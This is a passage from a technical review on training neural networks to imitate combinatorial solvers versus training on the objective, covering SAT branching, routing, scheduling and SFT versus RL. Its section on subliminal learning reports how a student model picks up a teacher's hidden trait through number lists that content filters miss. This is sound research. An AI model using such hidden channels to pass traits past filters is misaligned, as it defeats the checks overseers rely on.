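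Switching from independent to consistent labels reduced the optimality gap of the students' schedules, measured against the labels, from 9.1–28.5% to 2.2–4.5%. Since the two sets of labels differ, a fairer measure is how long the commercial solver needs to match a student's schedule. This time rose from 24 seconds to 550 on one problem with 20 jobs and 20 machines, but only from 27 seconds to 45 on another of the same size.

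Kotary and colleagues found the same effect on three power grids with some interchangeable generators. Choosing among these generators by a consistent rule reduced the gap from 3.8–22.9% to less than 1%.

They attribute the result to the student's limited capacity. Their networks compute functions made of straight pieces, and a smaller network can make fewer pieces. Solver answers that change abruptly need many pieces with very different slopes, so a network of a given size approximates them badly. The remedy has a drawback when variety is desirable. For example, staff may want their shifts to rotate, but the student would give them nearly the same rota every week.

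### Whether a student can surpass its solver

A student can be more accurate than its labels if their errors are random, because training with a squared loss averages out random errors but keeps systematic ones. If a registration solver always places a point 0.5 mm short and adds a random error of typically 1 mm, its typical error is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.12$ mm. An ideal student would have only the 0.5 mm systematic error.

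A solver's mistakes can average out even when the solver is deterministic, as long as the student cannot predict them from the instance. Predictable mistakes act as systematic errors, which a flexible student learns along with the correct answers.

In language models, research on this question goes back to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models often did better than the weak ones. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. In pseudo-label correction, the student gives the right answer where the label was wrong. In coverage expansion, it learns to handle examples that the labels did not cover well.

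*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. The idea is easiest to see with squared distances. Let $f^\star$ be the correct function, $f_w$ the weak teacher and $f_s$ the student. Suppose the functions available to the student include $f^\star$ and every average of two available functions, and that training finds the one closest to the teacher. Then

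$$\|f^\star - f_w\|^2 \ \ge\ \|f^\star - f_s\|^2 + \|f_s - f_w\|^2.$$

For example, suppose the correct answers on three evenly spaced inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and the teacher answers 1, 2.6 and 3. A student that can only draw straight lines fits the teacher's answers best with 1.2, 2.2 and 3.2. The teacher's squared error is 0.36, the student's is 0.12, and their squared disagreement is 0.24. If the teacher had answered 1.2, 2.2 and 3.2, the student would have copied it exactly and not improved on it.

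The student in this example improves on its teacher because it can't represent the teacher's error. A large network can represent almost any error, so it may lose this advantage if training continues until it fits every label. The same paper therefore warns against training the strong model for too long. Its bounds also show that a poor teacher still limits the student.

A strong language model also has knowledge from its earlier training, which the weak labels may merely bring out. A network that learns a solver's job from scratch has no such knowledge. In the chess experiment, the student was rated 2299 in a tournament among programs, and the Stockfish version that labelled its data was rated 2711. Fan and colleagues' registration network also did slightly worse than both its solvers when it trained by imitation alone. Ruoss and colleagues count this limit as a safety advantage, because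 a student unlikely to do much better than its solver is also unlikely to develop surprising new abilities.

### Hidden traits in a neural teacher's data

When the teacher is itself a neural network, a student may pick up traits unrelated to the task. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a language model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then train a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy names cats more often than it did before training when asked for its favourite animal.

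A short calculation shows why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same parameters $\theta_0$. Suppose the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\Delta$, so that its parameters are $\theta_0 + \Delta$. On any input $x$, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. One training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

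$$\Delta^\top \big(\eta\, J^\top J \Delta\big) = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The overlap is never negative, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher on number lists therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher's parameters, and so towards the trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) similarly analyses networks with a task output and an unrelated one. Both outputs depend on the same hidden layers, so copying the unrelated output can improve the student on the task. If the student and teacher start from different parameters, their slopes differ and the argument no longer determines which way the student moves.

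Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that a shared starting point is necessary for transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found exceptions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained many students on number lists from a teacher with the trait and compared them with control students whose data came from a teacher without it. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the target animal, and how far those students typically exceeded their own matched control. Pythia and OLMo are families of open language models.

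| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
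| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer exceeded chance in every row, so a shared starting point is not strictly necessary, but the effect was much weaker without one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often followed long training that damaged the student's general language ability. When the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word, pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage, and the trait passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

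The training method matters too. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions that precede a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it received the same instructions as in training, but in 12.9% when it received none. They therefore call the effect a fragile artifact of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues obtained it in a small Pythia model while training all the parameters, so LoRA is not always necessary.

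Researchers also disagree about what in the data carries the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), much of the effect depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next words or digits, and excluding these positions from training mostly removes the effect. In earlier experiments, shuffling the numbers had sharply reduced the effect. But when Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random, keeping only how often the teacher used each one, between 40% and 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models and between 5% and 36% in OLMo models. A filter that looks for mentions of the trait would miss all of these signals. The trait may also change during transfer, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

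A classical solver such as Concorde has no trained parameters to share with its student and no preferences unrelated to its task, so the calculation above does not apply. The calculation would apply if designers trained a network to imitate Concorde and then used that network to label data for a copy of the same model. The second student could then pick up traits of the first that Concorde never had, even if all the labels were optimal tours.

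## Learned decisions inside a sound SAT solver

A network that makes only some of a solver's decisions can preserve the solver's guarantees, which are lost when a student replaces the solver. In a SAT solver such as CaDiCaL, the network usually handles branching, which means choosing which variable to set next and whether to try true or false first. The solver still works out the consequences, learns clauses from contradictions and produces the certificate. Because correctness doesn't depend on the network, designers can train it either to imitate a trusted solver or directly on the objective, and compare the results by the length of the search.

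### Why a bad branch costs only time

A branch is a guess that the solver undoes if it leads to a contradiction. The solver reports "unsatisfiable" only after deriving a contradiction that doesn't depend on any guess. Blanchette, Fleury and colleagues (2018) proved this in *A Verified SAT Solver Framework with Learn, Forget, Restart, and Incrementality*, using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their branching rule lets the solver pick any variable that has no value yet and set it to true or false, and the theorems hold whatever it picks. The conditions apply to other parts of the solver, which must, for example, work out all forced values before guessing again.

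The guarantee does not ensure a practical running time. Blanchette and colleagues give a worst-case bound on the order of $3^V$ backward jumps for $V$ variables, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$ for 100 variables.

A bad choice of branching variable can waste time. If we add 20 unrelated variables to the four contradictory clauses over x and y from the background section, a plain backtracking solver that sets the unrelated variables first may rediscover the same contradiction for each of their million or so combinations. Clause learning prevents this here, because the first contradiction yields the clause "x", which doesn't mention the other variables. In harder formulas, a refutation needs many learned clauses, and the branches determine which ones the solver learns. According to *Too much information*, theorists have proved that a clause-learning solver with ideal branching can efficiently reproduce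 any proof by resolution, the standard way of deriving new clauses from old ones.

Most solvers branch on the variable with the highest activity score, which reflects how often a variable has taken part in recent contradictions, or conflicts. After $t$ conflicts the score is

$$\text{Score}(x,t) = \sum_{i \le t} \mathbb{1}[x \text{ took part in conflict } i]\;\rho^{\,t-i}.$$

In MiniSat, a small and widely used solver, $\rho$ is 0.95, so a conflict 100 steps back counts for 0.6% as much as the latest one. This rule takes almost no time to compute, whereas one run of a network on an industrial formula can take a second or more. A solver makes tens of thousands of assignments per second, as Selsam and Bjørner (2019) note in *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, so designers have to use the network sparingly.

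### Labels from finished runs

Selsam and Bjørner trained their network, NeuroCore, to predict whether a variable belongs to an unsatisfiable core, a property they expected to be useful. The solver Z3 refuted more than 150,000 formulas, mostly pieces of harder ones, and a proof checker identified the clauses each refutation used. The labels recorded which variables appeared in those clauses. This is supervised learning from a solver's output, but the network doesn't learn to copy branching decisions. Every 100 seconds, a modified MiniSat runs the network and replaces all the activity scores with the network's predictions.

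The modified solver solved 205 of 400 problems from the 2018 SAT Competition, compared with 187 for the original. The same change raised Glucose, another solver, from 186 to 206. But Glucose solved just as many competition problems when Selsam and Bjørner gave it random scores instead of the network's, so the gain there apparently came from occasionally resetting the scores, not from the labels. The labels did matter on 303 scheduling problems, whose easier subproblems had been in the training data. Glucose solved 20% more of them with the network's scores and 2.5% fewer with random ones.

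*Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) copies a solver's branching decisions directly. A full record of a solver's run includes many decisions that the solver later undid, so the paper's method, ImitSAT, first removes them. In the paper's example, the solver sets $x_4$ and $x_3$ to true, reaches a conflict, tries $x_3$ false, reaches another conflict and switches $x_4$ to false. It then sets $x_1$ and $x_2$ to true and finds a solution. The shortened record, called a KeyTrace, keeps only "$x_4$ false, $x_1$ true, $x_2$ true" and the values that these force.

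On formulas with 61 to 100 variables, replaying the KeyTraces produced 0.15% of the original conflicts and about 4% of the propagations (steps that set a forced variable). Propagation took 89% of the solver's time, so a student that imitated the KeyTraces perfectly would be very fast. The student predicts each decision from the formula and the KeyTrace so far, and trains with the same cross-entropy loss as a network that builds tours city by city.

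All the random training formulas had solutions, so each KeyTrace leads directly to the solution MiniSat happened to find. The student in effect learns to predict a satisfying assignment one value at a time.

The solver uses the network only for its first three or five decisions, and falls back on its own rule if the network picks a variable that already has a value. The early decisions matter most. On 100-variable formulas, using the network for the first three decisions reduced the median number of propagations to 76% of MiniSat's, while using it for three decisions after the solver had made the first three itself reduced the median to 87%.

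The next table gives the median number of propagations as a percentage of MiniSat's. Graph-Q-SAT is an earlier network that learned to branch by reinforcement learning. Both networks made three decisions per formula.

| Formulas | KeyTrace replay | ImitSAT | Graph-Q-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50 variables | 17 | 74 | 71 |
| Random, 100 variables | 3 | 76 | 85 |
| JNH (satisfiable) | 18 | 100 | 129 |
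| AIM (satisfiable) | 55 | 88 | 120 |
| PARITY (satisfiable) | 11 | 30 | 82 |
| PHOLE (unsatisfiable) | 97 | 100 | 103 |
| PRET (unsatisfiable) | 56 | 42 | 88 |

ImitSAT did better than Graph-Q-SAT on every row except the first, although some of the named families seem to contain only four or five test formulas. The time savings were much smaller. On the 50 hardest formulas with 61 to 100 variables, ImitSAT took 6.11 seconds and MiniSat took 6.44. On those with 16 to 30 variables, ImitSAT was slower, taking 0.85 seconds to MiniSat's 0.53. Zhang and colleagues used a version of MiniSat written in Python. A compiled solver would be much faster, so the network's running time would be a larger share of the total.

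### Training on the length of the search

Selsam and Bjørner had tried reinforcement learning too, with little success. A formula can have a huge number of variables to choose from, and the solver may run for a long time before there is any feedback on a decision. Tönshoff and Grohe (2025), in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, reduce both difficulties by training on easy formulas and treating the whole search as the result of a single choice. In their method, RLAF, the network runs once, before the search, and gives each variable $x$ a positive weight $w(x)$ and a preferred value $p(x)$. The solver then branches on

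$$\hat x = \arg\max_x\; w(x)\cdot \text{Score}(x)$$

and tries $p(\hat x)$ first. If x has score 10 and weight 1 while y has score 6 and weight 2, the solver picks y. The weights stay fixed, but the scores change as the search goes on, so the network influences every decision without running again.

During training, the program draws 40 random settings of the weights and preferred values for each formula, centred on the network's output, and runs the solver with each. The reward $R_j$ for setting $j$ is minus the number of decisions the solver needed. Its group-relative advantage compares it with the other settings for the same formula:

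$$\hat A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If four settings need 100, 200, 300 and 400 decisions, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and training makes the first two more likely. The mean serves as the baseline in REINFORCE. Dividing by the standard deviation ensures that a formula that needs a thousand times as many decisions has no more influence than this one. Training for 2,000 rounds of 4,000 solver runs each took one to two days.

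Tönshoff and Grohe also tried using processor time as the reward, but it varied too much from run to run and made training less stable. The number of decisions is therefore a proxy for the time that users care about. The table shows average solve times in seconds, including the time spent running the network, and the change in the number of decisions. March is a solver that examines the likely effects of a branch before choosing it and is especially good at random formulas.

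| Largest test formulas | Glucose | With RLAF | Decisions | March | With RLAF | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT, satisfiable | 598.35 | 186.70 | −54% | 7.27 | 5.51 | −25% |
| Random 3-SAT, unsatisfiable | 1,895.62 | 1,112.71 | −6% | 27.49 | 27.51 | −1% |
| Graph colouring, satisfiable | 25.03 | 11.59 | −44% | 27.16 | 18.71 | −33% |
| Graph colouring, unsatisfiable | 193.96 | 155.23 | −9% | 313.57 | 197.12 | −39% |
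| Code-breaking, unsatisfiable | 162.45 | 64.95 | −60% | 467.38 | 169.22 | −66% |

Glucose became more than twice as fast on three of the five kinds of formula, all larger or harder than those in training. The number of decisions was only a loose proxy for running time. On unsatisfiable random formulas, Glucose made 6% fewer decisions but took 41% less time. March made 1% fewer decisions and took no less time, because running the network took at least as long as the time it saved. A network that reduced decisions without saving time would make the solver slower, but it could not make an answer wrong.

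Some of the gains for Glucose also shrink as formulas grow. On unsatisfiable random formulas, the saving in decisions was 30% with 300 variables, 14% with 350 and 6% with 400. On unsatisfiable colouring problems, it fell from 51% on graphs of 400 nodes to 9% on graphs of 600. March's saving on the same colouring problems fell only from 44% to 39%. Choosing the right solver can matter more than guiding it with a network, since March without a network solved the largest unsatisfiable random formulas about 40 times as fast as Glucose with one.

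To compare RLAF with training on expert-chosen labels, Tönshoff and Grohe trained networks of the same design to predict either unsatisfiable cores or the backbone, the set of literals that are true in every solution. They converted each prediction $q(x)$ into a weight $w(x) = 1 + \alpha\, q(x)$ and tuned $\alpha$ separately for each solver and kind of formula. Both kinds of training therefore used the same guided rule, unlike in NeuroCore.

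RLAF beat core prediction on the colouring and code-breaking problems with both solvers. With Glucose, backbone prediction beat RLAF only on the smallest satisfiable random formulas. With March, backbone prediction and RLAF were about equal on satisfiable random formulas, but backbone prediction made the solver about 10% slower on unsatisfiable ones. Core labels were useless for unsatisfiable random formulas because almost every variable belonged to the core, and backbone labels were useless for colouring problems, which have no backbone because the colours can always be swapped.

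Most of RLAF's advantage here probably comes from the training signal, but some may come from learning which value to try first for each variable. The core-trained networks set only the weights and always tried "true" first. The experiment doesn't compare RLAF with a student that copies good branching decisions. On colouring and code-breaking problems, most variables that RLAF gave high weights were in the core, so training on the reward partly reproduced the experts' idea.

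### Copying the solver only when no tested branch was better

A solver's choice may be a poor label, since a different branch might have led to a shorter search. *SAT-ACT* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests alternatives before deciding whether to copy it. The method stops CaDiCaL just before a decision and selects up to eight variables, including the one the solver would pick. For each variable and each of its two values, it repeats the search to reach exactly the same state, forces that one decision and lets the solver continue within a fixed budget. The solver can still undo the forced decision, so every run that finishes gives the correct answer for the original formula.

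Three criteria decide which of two branches is better:

- **Completion:** a branch whose run finishes within the budget beats one whose run doesn't.
- **Search cost:** among finished runs, a branch wins if it needs no more conflicts, propagations, decisions or restarts than the other, and fewer of at least one.
- **Directness:** among finished runs, a branch wins if it reaches the answer more directly. For a satisfiable formula, it is best to need no further decisions, conflicts or restarts, and next best to need further decisions but no conflicts or restarts. For an unsatisfiable one, it is best to need no further decisions.

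The program records a preference only if at least one criterion supports it and none opposes it. In this made-up example, no run restarts:

| Branch | Finished | Conflicts | Propagations | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 10 | 200 | 15 |
| B | Yes | 12 | 240 | 18 |
| C | Yes | 8 | 260 | 14 |
| D | No | – | – | – |

A beats B, and A, B and C all beat D. C needs fewer conflicts than A or B but more propagations, so it is left unranked against them. A single score would have ranked all three. If the solver had chosen C, its choice would count as a good example because no tested branch beat C, but B would not count because A beat it.

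The network gives each branch $a$ a score $s(a)$, and the training loss for one state is

$$\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-(s(a)-s(b))}\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\gamma\,\big(-\log p_\theta(a_{\text{solver}})\big).$$

$P$ is the set of pairs in which $a$ beat $b$, and $p_\theta$ turns the scores into probabilities. The gate $\gamma$ is 1 if no tested branch beat the solver's choice and 0 otherwise. Only the second term is imitation. The first depends on the measured search effort, which makes it closer to training directly on the objective, although all the solver runs happen before training starts.

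Sun and colleagues tested the parts of this loss using the same network and solver, with at most five calls per formula. The three families come from Li and colleagues' benchmark, described earlier. The table gives the change in conflicts compared with unguided CaDiCaL.

| Training signal | SR | Community Attachment | Popularity-Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's choices only | −30.8% | −9.4% | −16.3% |
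| Preferences only | −41.5% | −20.8% | −36.6% |
| Preferences and all the solver's choices | −41.0% | −17.5% | −33.6% |
| Preferences and a random selection of the solver's choices | −42.3% | −20.0% | −37.0% |
| Preferences and gated choices (SAT-ACT) | −42.5% | −20.9% | −43.7% |

These rows give the clearest evidence on the training signal, since little else differs between them. Learning from outcomes did much better than copying the solver, and adding all the solver's choices to the preferences made results worse. The gate made a clear difference only on Popularity-Similarity formulas. On the other two families, its advantage over preferences alone was a percentage point or less.

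Oddly, a network trained only to copy CaDiCaL's choices reduced CaDiCaL's conflicts by 31% on SR formulas. The network may have averaged out some of the solver's poor choices. Simply disturbing the solver may also help, as random scores did in NeuroCore's test, but none of the five versions branches at random to check this.

### Six methods inside CaDiCaL

Sun and colleagues also put earlier methods into the same version of CaDiCaL, keeping each method's way of guiding the search. The table shows the change in conflicts and the network's total running time per SR formula. SATformer, like NeuroCore, predicts unsatisfiable cores, but it sets the solver's scores only once.

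| Method | Training signal | Calls | SR | Community Attachment | Popularity-Similarity | Network time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroCore | Core labels | Up to 5 | −38.4% | −6.1% | −22.3% | 48 ms |
| SATformer | Core labels | 1 | −12.2% | −10.6% | −15.4% | 49 ms |
| ImitSAT | Imitation | Up to 5 | −0.4% | +1.5% | −1.8% | 73 ms |
| Graph-Q-SAT | Reinforcement learning | Up to 5 | −24.4% | −6.7% | −3.9% | 103 ms |
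| RLAF | Reinforcement learning | 1 | −27.0% | −23.4% | −20.1% | 15 ms |
| SAT-ACT | Preferences and gated imitation | Up to 5 | −42.5% | −20.9% | −43.7% | 69 ms |

This table ranks complete methods rather than training signals. NeuroCore and SATformer learn from the same kind of label, yet they differ by 26 percentage points on SR formulas, and their order reverses on Community Attachment. Graph-Q-SAT and RLAF both use reinforcement learning, yet they differ by 17 points on Community Attachment. Network design and how the solver uses the predictions can therefore affect results as much as the training signal does. Increasing the number of calls from three to five also raised SAT-ACT's reduction on Community Attachment from 11% to 21%.

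ImitSAT's poor result is especially hard to blame on imitation, because the network in the previous table that copied only CaDiCaL's choices did far better. Zhang and colleagues had reported good results for ImitSAT in CaDiCaL too, with a median of 66% of the usual propagations on random 100-variable formulas. In Sun and colleagues' test, the median was between 99% and 102%. Sun and colleagues' formulas have up to 200 variables and half are unsatisfiable, while Zhang and colleagues' random formulas were smaller and all had solutions. ImitSAT also reads each formula as a single sequence of numbers, and Sun and colleagues suggest that it has difficulty with long sequences.

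None of these reductions saved time on the three families. CaDiCaL often solves such formulas within milliseconds, so running any of the networks takes longer than the search it shortens. For harder problems, Sun and colleagues trained SAT-ACT separately on SAT Competition formulas from 2017 to 2022 and tested it on the 1,200 from 2023 to 2025, calling the network three times per formula. The guided solver solved 773 and the unguided one 768, a difference that could be due to chance. On the 752 that both solved, the guided solver took 10% less time in total, including a wait of about ten seconds per network call, though it was slower on 304 of them. The two versions agreed on every answer.

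## Imitation followed by optimization

SAT-ACT combines imitation with measured outcomes in a single loss, but many systems use the two signals one after the other. Imitation comes first because an untrained network rarely produces an answer worth reinforcing. Suppose a model solves each problem once in a million tries. With eight tries per problem, reinforcement learning has a successful answer to reinforce on about one problem in 125,000. If imitation first raises the success rate to 10%, that share rises to 57% of problems. Training on the objective can then correct errors left by imitation. Removing either stage made ResizeCO, the routing network described earlier, clearly worse at 1,000 cities.

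### A routing model trained in two stages

Irazusta Garmendia (2026), in *A First Guess Is Rarely the Final Answer*, trained a network called NICO to improve complete tours. Each move removes two links and reconnects the tour by reversing the stretch between them. NICO scores every possible move. The score is the exact saving in length, which the program computes, plus a correction that the network learns. The program then picks a move at random, favouring high scores. It makes ten times as many moves as there are cities and keeps the shortest tour it finds.

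In both training stages, the program draws a random problem and a random tour, then has a frozen copy of the network make a random number of moves. Training starts from the resulting tour. The network therefore trains on the kinds of tour it will encounter in use, unlike a network trained on a solver's finished tours.

In the imitation stage, the problems have 20 to 50 cities, and the teacher is a program that tries every sequence of two moves. A 50-city tour allows 1,175 moves, so there are about 1.4 million sequences to try. With 1,000 cities there would be about 250 billion. Several first moves may lead to an equally short tour, so the label is the whole set $A^\star$ of best first moves, and the loss for a tour $s$ is

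$$\ell(s) = -\log \sum_{a \in A^\star} p_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The network can put its probability on any of these moves without penalty, which avoids the trouble with arbitrary labels described earlier.

The reinforcement learning stage uses problems with 20 to 100 cities. From each starting tour, the program makes 20 separate runs of 32 moves. A run's reward is the percentage by which it shortens the best tour found so far, minus the average for the 20 runs. Once any run has reached the best length in the group, later moves receive no credit.

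| Training | Time | Gap at 100 cities | Gap at 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 100 rounds | Under 12 hours | 0.75% | 2.28% |
| Imitation, 500 rounds | About 12 hours | 0.64% | 2.08% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43 hours | 0.31% | 1.70% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 12 hours | 0.12% | 1.14% |

Training by imitation brought quick improvement that then levelled off, probably because the teacher looks only two moves ahead. Reinforcement learning alone achieved better results but took much longer. Part of the second stage's benefit may come from training on larger problems rather than from the reward.

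The design of the network mattered more than either stage. Without the exact savings in the scores, the gap at 1,000 cities rose from 1.13% to more than 1,600%. With the savings but no network, the gap was 5.14%. LKH still has a much smaller gap, at 0.002% in 11 minutes for 128 problems, against 1.13% in 7 minutes for NICO.

### Labels from the model's own best answers

A model can also supply its own labels. In self-improvement, it produces several answers to each problem, a program scores them on the objective, and the best one becomes the label for the next round of imitation, which uses the ordinary imitation loss. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* lists SIL, a 2025 network of this type, among those trained on labels. The survey's rule that a student is unlikely to surpass its teacher matters less here because the labels improve along with the student.

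If a model solves every problem 10% of the time, the best of eight answers is correct for 57% of problems. If the next round of training raised the model's success rate to 57% on every problem, the best of eight would then be correct 99.9% of the time. Real progress is slower and less even, because some problems are much harder than others, and the model gets no good label for a problem if it never finds a good answer.

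The method also depends on how exact the score is. With an exact score such as tour length, choosing the best-scoring answer does no harm. With image similarity, the program could select deformations that squeeze tissue, and the next round would train the model to produce more of them.

### Following the objective at test time

The objective can also be used after training. *T2T* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains a diffusion network on tours from Concorde and LKH, much as DIFUSCO does. For a new problem, the network first produces a tour. The program then adds some noise to it, removes the noise in ten steps that favour shorter tours, and turns the result into a valid tour. It usually does this three times and keeps the shortest tour.

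Let $x_t$ be the noisy tour at step $t$, written as zeros and ones for the links, and let $\ell$ be the length of the tour that the network currently predicts from it. Each guided step draws the next version from

$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) \;\propto\; p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\, \exp\!\big(-\nabla_{x_t}\ell^{\top} x_{t-1}\big).$$

If the network gives a link a probability of 50% and the slope of $\ell$ for that link is 0.5, guidance multiplies its odds by $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, and the probability falls to 38%.

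With this objective alone, the network could minimize length by selecting no links at all. Li, Guo and colleagues left the rules for a valid tour out of the guidance because those rules are hard to express in a formula. The network's training on real tours keeps the selection close to a tour, and the final decoding step guarantees a valid one.

The table gives the gap in percent with greedy decoding and no further local search.

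| Cities | DIFUSCO | T2T |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 9.41 | 5.09 |
| 1,000 | 11.24 | 8.87 |

Extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement. At 500 cities, the best of four DIFUSCO tours had a gap of 5.65% and took 19 minutes for the test set, while T2T took 5 minutes. But T2T also reworks a tour instead of starting again, and these results don't separate the effect of reworking from that of the guidance. T2T beat DIFUSCO in 15 of the 16 combinations of four training sizes and four test sizes. The exception was training on 50 cities and testing on 1,000. The guidance relies on the network's predictions, which are probably least accurate in that case.

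### A language model trained on solvers' answers

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, used both signals to train the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The model reads a problem as text, including hints such as each city's two nearest neighbours, and writes out a solution without running any code. For each of seven kinds of problem, it first learned to imitate solver answers to 500,000 instances, then trained with reinforcement learning on at most 3,200 more.

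The reward has one part for satisfying the problem's constraints and another, $\alpha/(1+\text{gap})$, for quality. An answer in the wrong format gets no reward. The gap is measured relative to the solver's answer, so the second stage still needs the solver, but only for comparison.

The next table shows the share of valid answers and, in brackets, their average gap. In orienteering, the aim is to collect as much value as possible within a distance limit. In vehicle routing, each vehicle has a limited capacity.

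| Problem | Imitation | With reinforcement learning | With the best of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 89% (2.30%) | 91% (2.32%) | 100% (1.07%) |
| Orienteering | 54% (2.32%) | 92% (4.25%) | 100% (1.85%) |
| Vehicle routing | 59% (6.02%) | 80% (8.27%) | 100% (4.53%) |
| Job-shop scheduling | 100% (11.01%) | 100% (10.94%) | 100% (8.20%) |

Imitation taught the model what good answers look like, but many of its answers slightly exceeded the distance limit or a vehicle's capacity. Jiang and colleagues call this over-greedy behaviour. It probably happens because the best answers use almost all of the permitted distance or capacity, so a small copying error can push an answer over the limit, and the imitation loss adds no extra penalty when it does. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to leave a margin below the limits.

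After reinforcement learning, the average gap rose on orienteering and vehicle routing, mainly because the model gave valid answers to more instances. The share of instances solved to within a given gap did not fall noticeably. On the travelling salesman problem, where the model's answers were already mostly valid, reinforcement learning changed almost nothing, and choosing the best of eight answers helped much more.

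### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

For language models, imitation usually takes the form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a trained model continues training on example answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks, each in a text version and an image version. In the card game GeneralPoints, the model must combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in testing. In V-IRL, the model follows directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in testing.

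The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. After initial fine-tuning, one copy continued with SFT and another switched to RL, using the same amount of computation. The table shows the percentage of games solved, or of navigation steps chosen correctly, under the new rules.

| Task | Starting point | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
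| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL improved the model's performance under rules it had not trained on, though only slightly in the card game, while further SFT left it almost unable to navigate. The results were similar when the visual appearance changed. When the model trained on routes in New York and navigated in other cities, its success rate rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

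The RL copy could also revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. In the text card game, ten rounds of checking improved performance under the new rules by 6 percentage points, but one round improved it by only half a point, so much of RL's advantage there depended on the feedback.

Chu and colleagues also found that RL needed imitation first. Without it, the model rambled and its answers were impossible to score, so RL could not improve it. But after too much imitation, RL could not restore performance under the new rules.

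### Later tests of the claim

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and traced much of it to training prompts that never change. In one task, they trained a model to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test instructions replaced these with numbers, the model solved no puzzles. When they kept the new instructions but scored the answers by the old commands, it succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still solve the puzzles but ignored the instructions, which had been identical in every training example.

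The table gives success rates in percent for a Qwen model. The varied prompts used random words as commands and explained what each one meant.

| Training | Original puzzles | Numbers as commands | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves | 98 | 0 | 35 | 19 |
| SFT on moves, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 33 | 9 |
| SFT on written reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 58 | 40 |
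| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 36 | 10 |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with new commands but not the one with harder puzzles, which required examples of reasoning. These results show that SFT need not collapse, but they are weak evidence that it matches RL. The reasoning examples came from another model trained by RL on the same task, so the students were copying a product of objective training. In Sokoban, the RL model earned its main reward for matching a search program's move rather than for solving the puzzle, which is closer to solver imitation by this report's definitions.

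Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to unequal amounts of data, which also affected the 2019 routing comparison. Their RL runs used eight answers per question, while SFT had usually used one correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. RL raised its average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one answer per question did worse. With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as RL had produced, SFT came close to RL. Adding 98,000 incorrect answers brought it level with RL or slightly ahead, perhaps because wrong answers still contain useful steps.

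Answers from the RL-trained version of the same model worked better than answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. A mixture of 90% RL-trained model answers and 10% Qwen3-14B answers beat RL. This mixture needs an RL run to produce most of its labels, so it doesn't replace RL.

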